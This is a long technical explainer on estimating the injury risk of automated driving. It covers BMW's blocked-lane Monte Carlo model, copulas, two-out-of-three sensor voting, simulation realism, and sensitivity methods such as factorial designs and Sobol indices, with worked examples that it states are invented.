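Data from customer cars can show how stopped cars are positioned in the road. But customer cars carry an older generation of sensors, so Werling and colleagues need a development fleet with the new sensors, and staged encounters on a test track, to measure how well the new sensors detect stopped cars.

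The network also accounts for part of the dependence between channels. High speed shortens all three detection distances at once, and the network represents this by including speed as their common cause. Once speed, offset and angle are fixed, the engineers treat the remaining variation as independent.

### Fitting the distributions

For each influence factor, the engineers try several standard curves and choose the one that best matches the fleet data. They set its parameters by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values that make the observed data most probable.

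A copula preserves the connections between the factors, which separate curves would lose. In the fleet data, for example, stopped cars that intrude deeply into the lane also tend to have a large offset. The engineers first convert every measurement into its rank, so a rank of 0.35 means that 35% of the measurements for that factor are lower. They then describe how the ranks of the different factors vary together. To create an artificial encounter, they draw a set of connected ranks and convert each back into metres, degrees or metres per second.

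BMW's example uses a Gaussian copula, which needs only one correlation for each pair of factors. The correlation between offset and intrusion depth is 0.24, and the one between speed and angle is practically zero. The engineers fit one copula for cars and another for lorries.

A Gaussian copula is simple, but it implies that the chance of one factor being extreme when another is extreme shrinks towards zero as the definition of "extreme" gets stricter. If real traffic combines extremes more often, the model will contain too few of the worst encounters, and a good match in the bulk of the data won't reveal this.

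The detection distances come from the 1,000 staged encounters. The engineers separate ordinary variation from outright failures, in which a channel never reports the car properly. The channels had zero, one and two such failures, and the rule of adding one miss and two trials turned these counts into probabilities of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. Example 6.13 of the paper gives these probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, which is ten times too small. With the printed values, the voter would appear to meet its limit comfortably, failing only about once in 9 million encounters.

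For the runs without a failure, the engineers use linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the influence factors that best predicts a result. In the example they predict the logarithm of the detection distance:

log(detection distance) = β₀ + β₁ × offset + β₂ × |angle| + β₃ × speed + noise

The three factors explain about 48% of the variance. The rest is noise, which the simulation adds at random to every encounter. The simulation must include it because collisions occur only when the detection distance is unusually short, and the noise produces many of these short distances.

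The simulation also makes an easily missed assumption that the noise in each channel is independent. If an unlisted condition shortens the detection distances of all the sensors, its effect becomes part of each channel's noise, which the simulation then draws separately. Suppose that noise makes each of three channels dangerously late in 1% of encounters. Two or more channels are late together in about 3 encounters out of 10,000 if the noise is independent, and in 100 out of 10,000 if it is entirely shared. Werling and colleagues have seen dependence between the position and speed errors within the camera channel, and suggest a second copula for the noise.

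### Braking, impact and injury

The rest of the chain is ordinary mechanics. Each channel requests braking as soon as the stopped car is both detected and closer than the safe distance

d_safe = v² / (2a) + v × T + margin

where v is the car's speed, a is its deceleration of 7 m/s² and T is the delay before the brakes act. The voter needs two requests, so it triggers at the middle one of the three distances. After subtracting the distance covered during the delay and the braking error, the engineers have the distance d that remains for braking. The collision speed is then

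v_crash = √(v² − 2ad)

If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time. If d is zero or less, it hits the obstacle at full speed.

Suppose the delay is half a second, there is no margin or braking error, and the three channels detect the stopped car at 40, 22 and 15 m. At 60 km/h the safe distance is 28 m. The first channel requests braking at that distance, and the second channel's request at 22 m triggers the brakes. Only 13.7 m remain after the delay, so the automated car hits the stopped car at about 33 km/h. At 40 km/h the safe distance is 14.4 m. All three channels have detected the stopped car by then, and the automated car stops in time. A pass mark of 28 m would have counted two of the three channels as failed in both cases, although the same sensor performance leads to a collision only at 60 km/h.

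The engineers assume that the automated car stays in the middle of its lane, so they count a collision only if the stopped car intrudes at least 1 m into the lane. Injuries depend mainly on how abruptly each vehicle changes speed. The engineers treat the vehicles as sticking together, so the collision speed is divided between them in inverse proportion to their masses. In a 33 km/h collision between two 2-tonne cars, each changes speed by about 17 km/h. If the obstacle is an 18-tonne lorry, the car changes speed by about 30 km/h and the lorry by about 3 km/h.

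Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes, gives the probability of injury for a given change in speed. One curve applies to the people in the automated car, which crashes head-on, and another to those in the stopped vehicle, which is struck from behind. If the two curves give probabilities g₁ and g₂, the probability that somebody in either vehicle is injured is g₁ + g₂ − g₁g₂.

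### A hundred thousand blocked lanes

No simple equation gives the average injury probability over all these variables, so the engineers use Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates an average from a large number of random cases. For each case, the computer draws values in the order set by the network's arrows. It starts with the type of vehicle, then draws the speed, offset, angle, intrusion depth and mass, and then the three detection distances and the braking error. From these it calculates the collision speed and the probability of injury. Most cases end with no collision and count as zero in the average.

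After 100,000 cases, Werling and colleagues get an average probability of 5.60 × 10⁻⁵ (± 1.08 × 10⁻⁵) for a severe or fatal injury, or 56 in a million encounters. The car meets a blocked lane 0.02 times per hour, so

0.02 × 5.60 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

Human drivers in the example cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour across all scenarios. This one scenario produces more than seven times that rate, even before the engineers apply the safety factor that the positive risk balance requires.

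The numbers are invented, but the way the design fails is instructive. The earlier voting calculation gave only 11 failures per million encounters, while the simulation gives 56 severe injuries per million. There must be even more collisions, since many cause no severe injury. The voting calculation counted only outright misses. Even if every double miss caused a severe injury, these would explain at most 11 of the 56. In roughly four fifths of the severe injuries, at least two channels detected the car, but braking still came too late.

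The ASIL B rating was correct, but it did not indicate this problem. Even if the developers had carried out every measure that ASIL B requires and built a faultless voter, the injury rate would have been the same. A higher ASIL would not have lengthened the detection distances either. BMW's engineers used sensitivity analysis to find a solution, and limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

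The margin of ± 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ covers only the random error from drawing 100,000 cases. In 95% of such simulations, the interval contains the value that the model implies. Drawing four times as many cases would halve the margin but would not correct a wrong injury curve or a missing influence factor. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the interval is valid only if the sample contains enough of the rare, severe cases. A double miss occurs about once in 90,000 encounters, so a run of 100,000 contains roughly one.

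The comparison with human drivers is also a little uneven. The model counts each crash that severely injures at least one person, whereas the human figure in the example counts injuries. A crash that severely injures three people would count once for the system but three times for human drivers. This favours the system, so correcting it would not make the design acceptable here, but it could change the result of a close comparison.

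### Assuming the worst instead

BMW's model requires a distribution for every node and an assumption about every missing arrow. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021) try to specify much less. In their example, a car drives at constant speed along a straight road on which stationary objects sometimes appear. A perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object many times a second, and the car brakes fully when an estimate falls below a threshold.

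The expected number of collisions is the number of objects multiplied by the probability of hitting one. The car hits an object only if every distance estimate in the last stretch before the braking point is too long. Successive images are similar, so nobody knows how often all these estimates are wrong together. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which one error means that every estimate is wrong. The probability of hitting an object is then at most the error probability of the best single estimate.

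If there is less than one object per 100 km and a single estimate is wrong less than once in 1,000 times, there is less than one collision per 100,000 km. The uncertainties can be combined just as cautiously by adding them. If each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 10% chance of being wrong.

For a target of one collision in a million kilometres at 90% confidence, they calculate that about 16,000 distance estimates and 26,500 km of observed road would probably be enough if both true rates are half their limits. Demonstrating the same rate by driving would take at least 2.3 million km without a collision.

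They also reverse the argument to prove that a system is unsafe, using the favourable assumption that errors are independent. If a car gets five estimates per object and each is wrong half the time, it hits 3% of the objects. With one object per 100 km, that is 30 times the limit of one collision in 100,000 km. A more realistic assumption would make the result worse.

Avoiding any assumption of independence is attractive, but it gives a pessimistic bound for a redundant design. Two of BMW's three channels could miss the same car in as many as 3 out of 1,000 encounters if every miss by the camera or the lidar coincided with one by the radar. This bound is about 270 times the calculated failure probability and no better than the worst channel alone, so the analysis would show no benefit from voting among three sensors. The method also stops at collisions and treats unnecessary braking as harmless,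 which Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021) use Bayesian networks as BMW does, but only for perception. At Bosch, they took a test car with four roof-mounted lidars, divided its surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 m, and gave each cell its own network. Experts drew the arrows in the networks, for example from weather to road condition, from road condition to reflections, and from reflections to missed objects. The probabilities came from about 20,000 recordings, mostly from motorways near Stuttgart.

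The result is a map of where the lidars miss objects, which engineers can redraw for a given condition. Misses were more common far from the car and for mostly hidden objects. Engineers can also use the networks to infer the probable cause of a miss. This is useful for improving a sensor, but it doesn't produce an injury rate because the model doesn't include braking or collisions.

The networks predicted misses with an accuracy of about 75%. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the lidars missed an object, and Adee and colleagues say in one place that they used test data and in another that they used training data. They also found cells with a miss rate of zero next to cells with high rates, and recommend collecting more data there. They set each probability to the observed proportion of misses, so a cell with few objects and no misses gets a miss probability of zero. BMW's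 rule of adding one miss and two trials prevents this error.

### What the model does not contain

A scenario that nobody has listed adds nothing to the calculated risk, so the total can look lower just because the list is short. Werling and colleagues rely on monitoring after the release to find overlooked scenarios. In their example, a team analyses every emergency stop manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock and can switch the system off on a stretch of road where such events cluster. This limits the harm from an unknown scenario, but the first customers still encounter it before the engineers know about it. Traffic may also change after the release, possibly because of the automated cars themselves.

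The simulation also leaves out software faults, because BMW's engineers assume that the ASIL measures have made them rare enough to ignore. Its injury rate therefore applies only to software without dangerous bugs.

The blocked-lane model leaves out errors in the lane estimate. In a separate example, Werling and colleagues observe no lane-estimation failures in 2,000 hours of driving, so their cautious rule gives a rate of one per 2,000 hours. If such a failure lasted ten seconds, it would coincide by chance with about 1.4 in a million blocked lanes. That is small compared with the simulated 56 severe injuries in a million, but nearly three times the original limit for the whole system. An error small enough to neglect in a poor design may therefore dominate the risk once engineers improve the design.

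Convenience also influences the choice of distributions. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, built a model in which a car moves at random between states such as "no hazard", "hazard overlooked" and "accident". They took the timing of more than 16,000 hazardous situations from drone recordings of German motorways. None of the standard curves fitted these timings well, but they used exponential distributions because a computer can then solve the model in seconds rather than days. This is reasonable for exploring a design but riskier in a safety case, where most of the harm comes from the extreme values that a poorly fitting curve misrepresents.

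### Whether the simulation matches the road

Even a complete model may describe the real world inaccurately. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that minor inaccuracies in a simulation can lead to significant errors in its results. For example, under the braking formula, a car that starts braking at 60 km/h with just enough room to stop when decelerating at 7 m/s² hits the obstacle at 16 km/h if the road allows only 6.5 m/s².

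Simulating camera images is harder than calculating a braking distance. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares a small model car's runs around indoor tracks with obstacles to the same runs in a simulator. The study tested a camera-based network that steers end to end and a conventional system that detects obstacles by lidar. It also tested mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while a computer inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

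| System and track | Failures in reality | In simulation | In mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator overestimated failures in some cases and underestimated them in others. It agreed with reality on an easy track, where every run succeeded, and for the lidar system in the unfamiliar room. The main cause of the errors was perception. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. Feeding fully simulated sensor data to a real car as it drove helped little, with 5 failures in 5 runs for the camera network and 2 in 8 for the lidar system on the difficult track. These are few runs with a toy-sized car, so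 the proportions don't carry over to a BMW, but they show that a simulator that is convincing on easy cases can still be useless on the ones that matter.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce differences between simulation and the road. It distinguishes false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails on the road, from false alarms, when it fails in simulation but passes on the road. False confidence is the more dangerous error when estimating an injury rate, though false alarms also waste engineers' time on defects that do not exist.

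About three quarters of the studies propose a way to make simulation more realistic. The reviewers sorted the measurements into sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies covered more than one of these, and three covered all four. A more realistic image may not change how the car drives, while a tiny timing error may decide whether it stops in time. The reviewers therefore recommend running matched tests in simulation and reality, including cases close to the limit, and reporting how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

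Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) have similar doubts, and regard a simulator as good enough only for a particular purpose. One pointed out that a network may behave differently once it has been compressed to run on the car's computer. The detection distances in a risk model should therefore come from the compressed version. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers have to compare simulated rain with real rain, because being able to control and repeat it does not make it credible.

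BMW's method avoids part of this problem because it never shows the networks an artificial image. The detection errors come from real sensors on a test track, and the simulation only combines them. When the engineers later test the actual braking software in a virtual world, they add errors drawn from the same model to the objects' true positions.

Test-track results may differ from those on the motorway, however, because BMW's engineers stage encounters with dummy targets, which may be easier or harder for the radar to detect than real cars. If they are easier, all 1,000 runs will overestimate the detection distance, and adding runs or simulated cases will not correct the error. The engineers would have to compare the staged encounters with the few real ones that their development fleet records. At one blocked lane every 50 hours, recording 1,000 real encounters would take 50,000 hours of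 driving.

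## Finding the parameters that drive the risk

In the simulation, the blocked lane alone causes severe injuries at more than seven times the rate at which human drivers cause them in all scenarios combined. BMW's engineers therefore have to change something, but the injury rate doesn't show what. A better radar, more accurate brakes, a lower top speed and more test data would all cost money, and some would hardly help. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each model input changes the result.

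In the conference abstract *Sensitivity Analysis within the Prospective Safety Integrity Framework*, Werling writes that developers can use sensitivity analysis to identify the components most worth improving and the assumptions that most need further evidence. ISO 21448 gives them no procedure for doing this. According to the abstract, the standard doesn't mention sensitivity analysis, while the later paper by Werling and colleagues says that the standard only mentions it.

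### Screening the driving conditions

Before engineers can model how far away a sensor detects a stopped car, they need to know which conditions affect that distance. Experts can name many candidates. BMW's engineers assume that a few of these conditions, and a few pairs of them, cause most of the variation, and run experiments to find them. Test drivers stage encounters on a track while the car records the raw sensor data and the true positions. The engineers can then run every new version of the software on the same recordings without repeating the drives.

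In the paper's example, a team tests four factors for one sensor channel, each at a low and a high setting:

| Factor | Low (−1) | High (+1) | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁: sideways offset of the stopped car | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | More of the car is visible |
| x₂: angle of the stopped car | 0° | 30° | A turned car reflects a weaker signal |
| x₃: speed of the automated car | 8 m/s | 17 m/s | The car travels farther while the software waits for consistent readings |
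| x₄: rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h | Droplets weaken the signal |

The team first changes one factor at a time. It starts with all four at the low setting, then raises each in turn while the other three stay low. This gives five combinations, or 100 runs at 20 runs each. The team concludes that offset and speed matter and that angle and rain probably don't.

The conclusion about the angle is wrong. Werling and colleagues generated the results from a formula, so the right answer is known:

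y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

The formula is invented, and a higher speed raises y in it, which contradicts the reason given in the table. Its last term is an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on another. The two terms with x₂ add up to −2x₂(1 + x₃). At low speed, x₃ is −1 and the bracket is zero, so the angle has no effect. The team changed the angle only at low speed, so it saw no effect. At high speed, the same change of angle lowers y by 8, while raising the offset adds only 2.

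The team will also overestimate the effect of speed, with a coefficient of about 5 instead of 3. In all its high-speed runs, the stopped car is at the low angle, where the interaction adds to the effect of speed.

A factorial design avoids both errors by testing every combination of settings. Four factors with two settings each give 16 combinations, and six runs of each make 96. With this design, the team detects the effect of the angle and its interaction with speed. Its confidence intervals are also about a third narrower than in the first plan, despite four fewer runs, because every run contributes to every estimate. To estimate the effect of the angle, the team compares 48 runs at the high angle with 48 at the low one. In the first plan, it could compare only 20 with 20, and the other 60 runs did not contribute to that estimate.

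With two settings per factor, each additional factor doubles the number of combinations, so ten factors would need 1,024. Engineers then test a selected fraction and assume that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. They also have to leave out impossible combinations, such as rain in a tunnel, and they cannot detect an effect that is strongest between the two settings.

An experiment can show that a factor's effect is small compared with others, but not that it is exactly zero. Werling and colleagues keep some weak factors because a factor that slightly impairs several channels at once can make them fail together. In a redundant system, this matters more than a stronger effect on one channel.

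Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used a much larger factorial design at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In their simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 48 km/h while five image-recognition networks looked for the sign. The researchers varied cloud, rain, fog and two angles of the sun at three levels each, and combined these with four degrees of obstruction, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. The networks' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 m. Dense fog and a low sun impaired recognition most, and obstructions delayed it further.

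This ranks the conditions by their effect on recognition, which can differ from their effect on safety. The formula that Vassilev and colleagues use gives a stopping distance of about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt, but they used the dry figure in all scenarios. Rain that barely affects the camera could still double the distance at which the car needs to recognise the sign. They also used disagreement among the networks as a measure of poor performance, but disagreement would be low if all five missed the sign.

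### Small changes to one input

Once engineers have a formula, they can calculate the effect of a small change directly. Local sensitivity analysis does this by differentiating the result with respect to one input at a time. For BMW's two-out-of-three voter, the derivative of the failure probability with respect to the first channel's failure probability p₁ is p₂ + p₃ − 2p₂p₃, where p₂ and p₃ belong to the other two channels. This is almost exactly the probability that one of the other two channels fails, because a miss by the first channel matters only then. The failure probabilities from the test track give these results:

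| Channel | Failure probability | Derivative | Proportional effect | Voter failures per million if this channel never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1/1002 | 0.0050 | 0.45 | 6 |
| Lidar | 2/1002 | 0.0040 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Radar | 3/1002 | 0.0030 | 0.82 | 2 |

The camera is the best sensor and has the largest derivative, because the other two channels are the weakest pair. Removing a fixed number of misses would therefore help most in the camera, but it has few left to remove. Engineers more often expect to reduce a channel's misses by some percentage. The proportional effect of doing so is the derivative multiplied by the channel's failure probability and divided by the voter's. Reducing the radar's misses by 10% makes the voter fail 8.2% less often, compared with 4.5% for the camera.

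The voter currently fails 11 times in a million encounters, and the limit for the blocked lane is 0.5. As the last column shows, even a radar that never failed would leave the voter at four times that limit, so the engineers have to improve at least two channels.

The analysis above assumes that the channels fail independently. If they also share one miss in 10,000 encounters, as in the earlier example, the proportional effect of the shared cause is 0.90, and the effect of the radar falls from 0.82 to about 0.08. An engineer who differentiates the formula without the shared cause would overlook the parameter with the largest effect and spend money on improving a less important one.

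A derivative is also valid only near the point where engineers calculate it. In the earlier example, the second of the three channels detects the stopped car at 22 m, and the automated car stops in time at any speed up to 51 km/h. Engineers who ran a local analysis at 45 km/h would therefore get a derivative of zero for the collision speed and conclude that driving speed is irrelevant. But at 53 km/h the automated car hits the stopped car at 12 km/h, and at 60 km/h it hits it at 33 km/h.

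Engineers sometimes multiply each derivative by the spread of the input, so that inputs that vary widely count for more. Werling and colleagues point out that this assumes a roughly linear model, which doesn't fit most hazard scenarios. They consider local analysis best suited to values that engineers set themselves, such as the threshold at which a safety mechanism intervenes.

### Dividing up the variance

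Global sensitivity analysis covers the whole range of every input. Its best-known measures are the Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the result among the inputs. The first-order index of an input xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

To calculate it, engineers hold xᵢ at one value and average y over all the other inputs. They repeat this for every value of xᵢ and see how much the averages vary. The total index also includes the interactions in which the input takes part:

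Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[y | all inputs except xᵢ]) / Var(y)

This is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when everything except xᵢ is known.

The formula from the screening experiment can serve as an example, without the noise and with each factor equally likely to be high or low, independently of the others. The average of y is 0 at low speed and 6 at high speed. These two equally likely values have a variance of 9, which is the square of the coefficient of x₃. The other terms also contribute the squares of their coefficients, so the total variance is 1 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 18.

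| Factor | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Offset (x₁) | 1/18 = 0.06 | 1/18 = 0.06 |
| Angle (x₂) | 4/18 = 0.22 | (4 + 4)/18 = 0.44 |
| Speed (x₃) | 9/18 = 0.50 | (9 + 4)/18 = 0.72 |
| Rain (x₄) | 0 | 0 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.78. The remaining 0.22 comes from the interaction between angle and speed, and is included in full in the total index of each. Engineers can fix an input at any convenient value if its total index is near zero, as rain's is here. A low first-order index isn't enough to justify this, because the input may still affect the result in combination with another.

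The total index, like the first-order index, is an average. If the engineers keep the speed low, the variance falls from 18 to 1, but if they keep it high, the variance only falls to 17. The first-order index of 0.50 reflects the mean of these two variances, 9, so it doesn't show that slow driving removes nearly all of the variation.

Engineers can't calculate the indices for a real simulation from a formula, so they estimate them from many runs. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), the number of runs grows in proportion to r(p + 2), where p is the number of inputs and r the number of samples. Ten inputs and 10,000 samples would take about 120,000 runs. Engineers often start with the Morris method, which needs fewer runs, to find the few inputs worth studying in detail. This method changes one input at a time, but repeats this from many starting points. It would have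 found the effect of the angle because some of the starting points would have been at high speed.

### Repairing the blocked lane

Werling and colleagues analysed the blocked lane with plots and reported no Sobol indices for it. Plots of the simulated cases against each input showed that injury probability depended mainly on the automated car's speed at the start of the encounter and hardly at all on how accurately the car controlled its braking. Another plot showed each case as a line through all the variables, with darker lines for more probable injuries. The high-speed cases had shorter detection distances in all three channels. High speed therefore made the car start braking later, and also lengthened the braking distance.

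The engineers considered two obvious remedies and rejected both. One was to stop waiting for several consistent readings. If a channel produces ten readings a second and waits for three, removing the wait would let it report the car 0.2 seconds earlier, which is 3.3 m at 60 km/h. In the example with detection at 22 m, this would reduce the collision speed from 33 to 23 km/h.

But the delay also filters out phantom objects. If each reading independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a phantom, a channel without the delay reports 36 phantoms an hour. With the delay, it reports about one every 28,000 hours. In practice, phantoms often last for several readings, so the delay helps less than this, but the engineers regarded it as indispensable. Without the delay, the voter would stop some of the additional phantoms, though fewer if the sensors tend to produce them at the same time.

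False braking can do more harm than its severity suggests, because it can happen at any time, whereas the car meets a blocked lane only once in 50 hours. A measure that prevented 90% of the severe injuries in the blocked-lane scenario would avoid about 10⁻⁶ severe injuries per hour. One additional false braking in 1,000 hours would cancel that benefit if one in 1,000 of these led to a severe injury. Engineers therefore have to weight each sensitivity by the risk of its scenario and check how changing the parameter affects the other scenarios.

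The other obvious remedy was to lower the maximum speed of the whole system, but this would have made it available much less often and left customers with little use for it.

The engineers found a better solution in the fleet data, which showed that cars usually stopped between two lanes because traffic in the neighbouring lane was congested. BMW therefore limited how much faster the automated car may drive than the traffic next to it, using local sensitivity analysis to set a limit that kept the total risk within the budget. The car slows down when a blocked lane is likely and can otherwise keep its speed.

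The engineers identified speed as the problem through sensitivity analysis, but they couldn't derive this remedy from it. For that they needed to know why cars stop between lanes, and the model described only how they stop there. The remedy also depends on perception, because the car has to measure the speed of neighbouring traffic correctly. The next version of the model should include errors in that measurement as a new input.

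The speed limit can prevent late braking, but it doesn't reduce outright misses by two or more channels, which occur in 11 of a million encounters. At 0.02 encounters per hour, these misses would cause 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour if each led to one, which is above the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The design can therefore succeed only if the lower speed also makes these collisions less severe, which it should, or if some of the stopped cars leave enough room to pass.

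Engineers can also use the analysis to decide where to collect data. BMW's model contains many cautious assumptions, for example that the sensors always make the largest error within their tolerances. Replacing such an assumption with measurements can lower the estimated risk without any change to the car, but measurements are expensive. Werling and colleagues advise replacing only the assumptions that contribute most to the estimate. The estimate doesn't always fall, because new data sometimes show that an early assumption was too optimistic.

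### Rankings in other driving studies

Speed was also the dominant factor in a study of motorway traffic. In *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic*, Le Maitre and Prorok (2020) simulated automated cars with different control settings. They examined how variation in 11 settings, such as target speed, politeness and preferred gap, affected the number of lane changes, average acceleration and traffic flow. When they varied one setting at a time, target speed had by far the strongest effect, and three others had weak but statistically significant effects.

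They then calculated Sobol indices from 36,000 simulated points. Target speed had an index of about 0.95 for all three measures, and every other index was indistinguishable from zero. Varying the target speed might have masked the weak effects, but they didn't reappear when it was held fixed. Some of them could be due to chance, since one or two false findings are expected with 11 settings, three measures and a significance level of 5%. One-at-a-time tests can therefore show effects that don't exist as well as miss real ones.

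The study's driving model is designed to be essentially free of crashes, so Le Maitre and Prorok used lane changes and acceleration as substitute measures of safety. The study therefore doesn't show that target speed causes 95% of accidents.

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) calculated accident probabilities instead. They extended the earlier model of German motorway hazards to roads with intersections, and set the boundary between slow and fast driving at 15 m/s. They compared failures of perception with failures of the driving policy, which decides how to respond to a hazard the car has detected.

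If perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000 and the driving policy was perfect, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 0.001. If perception was perfect and the policy failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵, that probability was 0.012. They conclude that safety is very sensitive to the driving policy. Improving perception helped most in fast driving between intersections, then in fast driving through them.

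The ranking of policy above perception depends heavily on what happens after the car overlooks a hazard. For this comparison, Popov and colleagues assumed that the car always detects the hazard after a short delay, and that no accident can happen before it does. That is why the simulated car has only a 0.2% chance of any accident, even though it has to brake dozens of times an hour and overlooks hundreds of hazards in 9,100 hours. They also call a miss rate of one in 1,000 very optimistic. With ten times as many misses, perception would contribute about as much to serious accidents as the policy does.

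Popov and colleagues' last comparison has two groups of five experiments, and the accident probability differs clearly between the groups but hardly within them. They attribute the difference to the policy's failure rate, which is ten times higher in the second group. But perception also fails more often in that group, so the comparison alone doesn't establish their explanation. A factorial design would have avoided this problem. Their explanation is probably still right, since a tenfold change in perception failures within the first group made no visible difference.

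A sensitivity analysis can also show when a better component is a waste of money. *Differential Benefit of Sensor System Field-of-View and Range* reconstructed real collisions with pedestrians and simulated an emergency brake with sensor ranges from 25 to 100 m. Ranges of 50 m or more improved the results by only about 1%. This is plausible because a car at 60 km/h can stop within 28 m under BMW's braking formula, so it doesn't yet need to react to a pedestrian 80 m away.

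### Replacing the simulation with a faster one

BMW's blocked-lane model consists of short equations, so a computer can run it millions of times, but other models are far slower. Rocas, García-González and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive surrogates of crashworthiness models for multi-purpose engineering analyses accounting for uncertainty*, report that simulating a single crash takes 18 hours or more. At that speed, computing Sobol indices for six uncertain inputs with 1,000 samples would take 8,000 runs, or more than 16 years on one machine.

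The usual solution is a surrogate model, a simple formula that engineers fit to a limited number of full simulations and then use instead of running more. Rocas and colleagues used kriging, which predicts the result at a new point as a weighted average of the results at known points. They tried it on a simplified metal part and could then evaluate 100,000 new cases with very little computation.

Driving software is harder to imitate because a neural network's output depends on an entire image. *GAS* (Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) solves this in two steps. In one example, a small vehicle drives between rows of crops and uses a camera to estimate its heading and its distance from the middle. Creating and processing images took more than 99% of the simulation time. The researchers first placed the vehicle at 121 combinations of heading and distance, recorded the network's errors under varying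 light and crops, and fitted formulas for the average error and its spread. They then fitted a polynomial with 70 terms to the whole vehicle, including its steering and movement.

Engineers can calculate Sobol indices directly from the coefficients of such a polynomial, much as in the example with y. Across five scenarios, the indices were wrong by 0.0004 on average and by 0.06 at most. An error of 0.06 is as large as the offset's index in the earlier example, so it could reverse the ranking of two minor inputs.

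The average speedup was only a factor of 1.4, because Joshi and colleagues still had to collect the network's errors. But they can reuse those errors when the designers change only the steering. Because the method averages over light and crops to obtain the error formulas, its indices apply only to the vehicle's heading and position, a limitation that the accuracy figures don't reflect. An engineer who wants to know whether low sun or tall plants cause more trouble needs a different analysis.

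A surrogate can be accurate on average and still be wrong near the boundary between a safe stop and a collision, where a small error changes the outcome. *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes* describes a method that concentrates on scenarios near this boundary before calculating the indices. A comparison method in *SimFusion* (2026) accepts the surrogate's prediction only if the whole margin of error is on one side of the boundary, and otherwise runs the full simulation.

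### When crashes are rare

Sobol indices, which measure each parameter's share of the variance, can understate the importance of a parameter that causes accidents. Suppose that a car normally stops 20 m short of an obstacle, and ordinary driving conditions add or subtract 5 m in every encounter. The sensors detect the obstacle 30 m too late in one encounter out of 1,000. Late detection causes every collision, but it contributes only 0.9 to the variance of the remaining distance, while ordinary conditions contribute 25. Their Sobol indices are therefore 0.03 for late detection and 0.97 for ordinary conditions.

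Engineers can correct this by replacing the remaining distance with an output that is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't, and calculating the indices for that. In the example, late detection then gets an index of 1 and the ordinary conditions get 0. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) calls this target sensitivity analysis. Conditional sensitivity analysis examines only the failures, to find what makes some worse than others.

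For rare events, engineers should not dismiss an input because its first-order index is small. Suppose that half of all encounters are fast, that one in 10,000 ends in a crash, and that a crash happens exactly when a fast encounter also meets some other, independent condition. The crash probability is then 0 at low speed and 2 in 10,000 at high speed. The variance of these two values is 10⁻⁸ and the variance of the crash itself is about 10⁻⁴, so speed has a first-order index of only 0.0001, although no crash would happen without high speed. Its total index is 0.5.

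Rare events are also hard to estimate. BMW's 100,000 simulated cases contain about one double miss, which is too few to show what causes double misses. Based on the margin of error that Werling and colleagues give, the standard deviation of the injury probability is about 31 times its average, so a small number of severe cases accounts for most of the variance.

One remedy is importance sampling, in which the computer draws dangerous values more often than they occur and gives each of them less weight. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) proposes another, which needs almost no extra computation once the engineers have a set of simulated failures. They compare the inputs in the failures with the inputs in general. If 90% of crashes but only 30% of encounters are fast, a fast encounter is three times as likely as the average one to end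 in a crash. The method works for first-order indices with any number of inputs, but for total indices only with a few.

### Inputs that vary together

The standard interpretation of Sobol indices requires independent inputs, but the conditions on a road are seldom independent. In BMW's fleet data, the sideways offset of a stopped car and its intrusion into the lane have a correlation of 0.24. Suppose a result is the sum of these two, each with a variance of 1. Each then has a first-order index of 0.62, so together they appear to explain 124% of the variance. Each has a total index of only 0.38, although the total index is supposed to include the first-order effect.

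The numbers are correct, but they no longer divide up the variance. Engineers who learn the offset also learn something about the intrusion, so the offset's first-order index includes part of the intrusion's effect. Its total index includes only the effect that remains once the intrusion is known.

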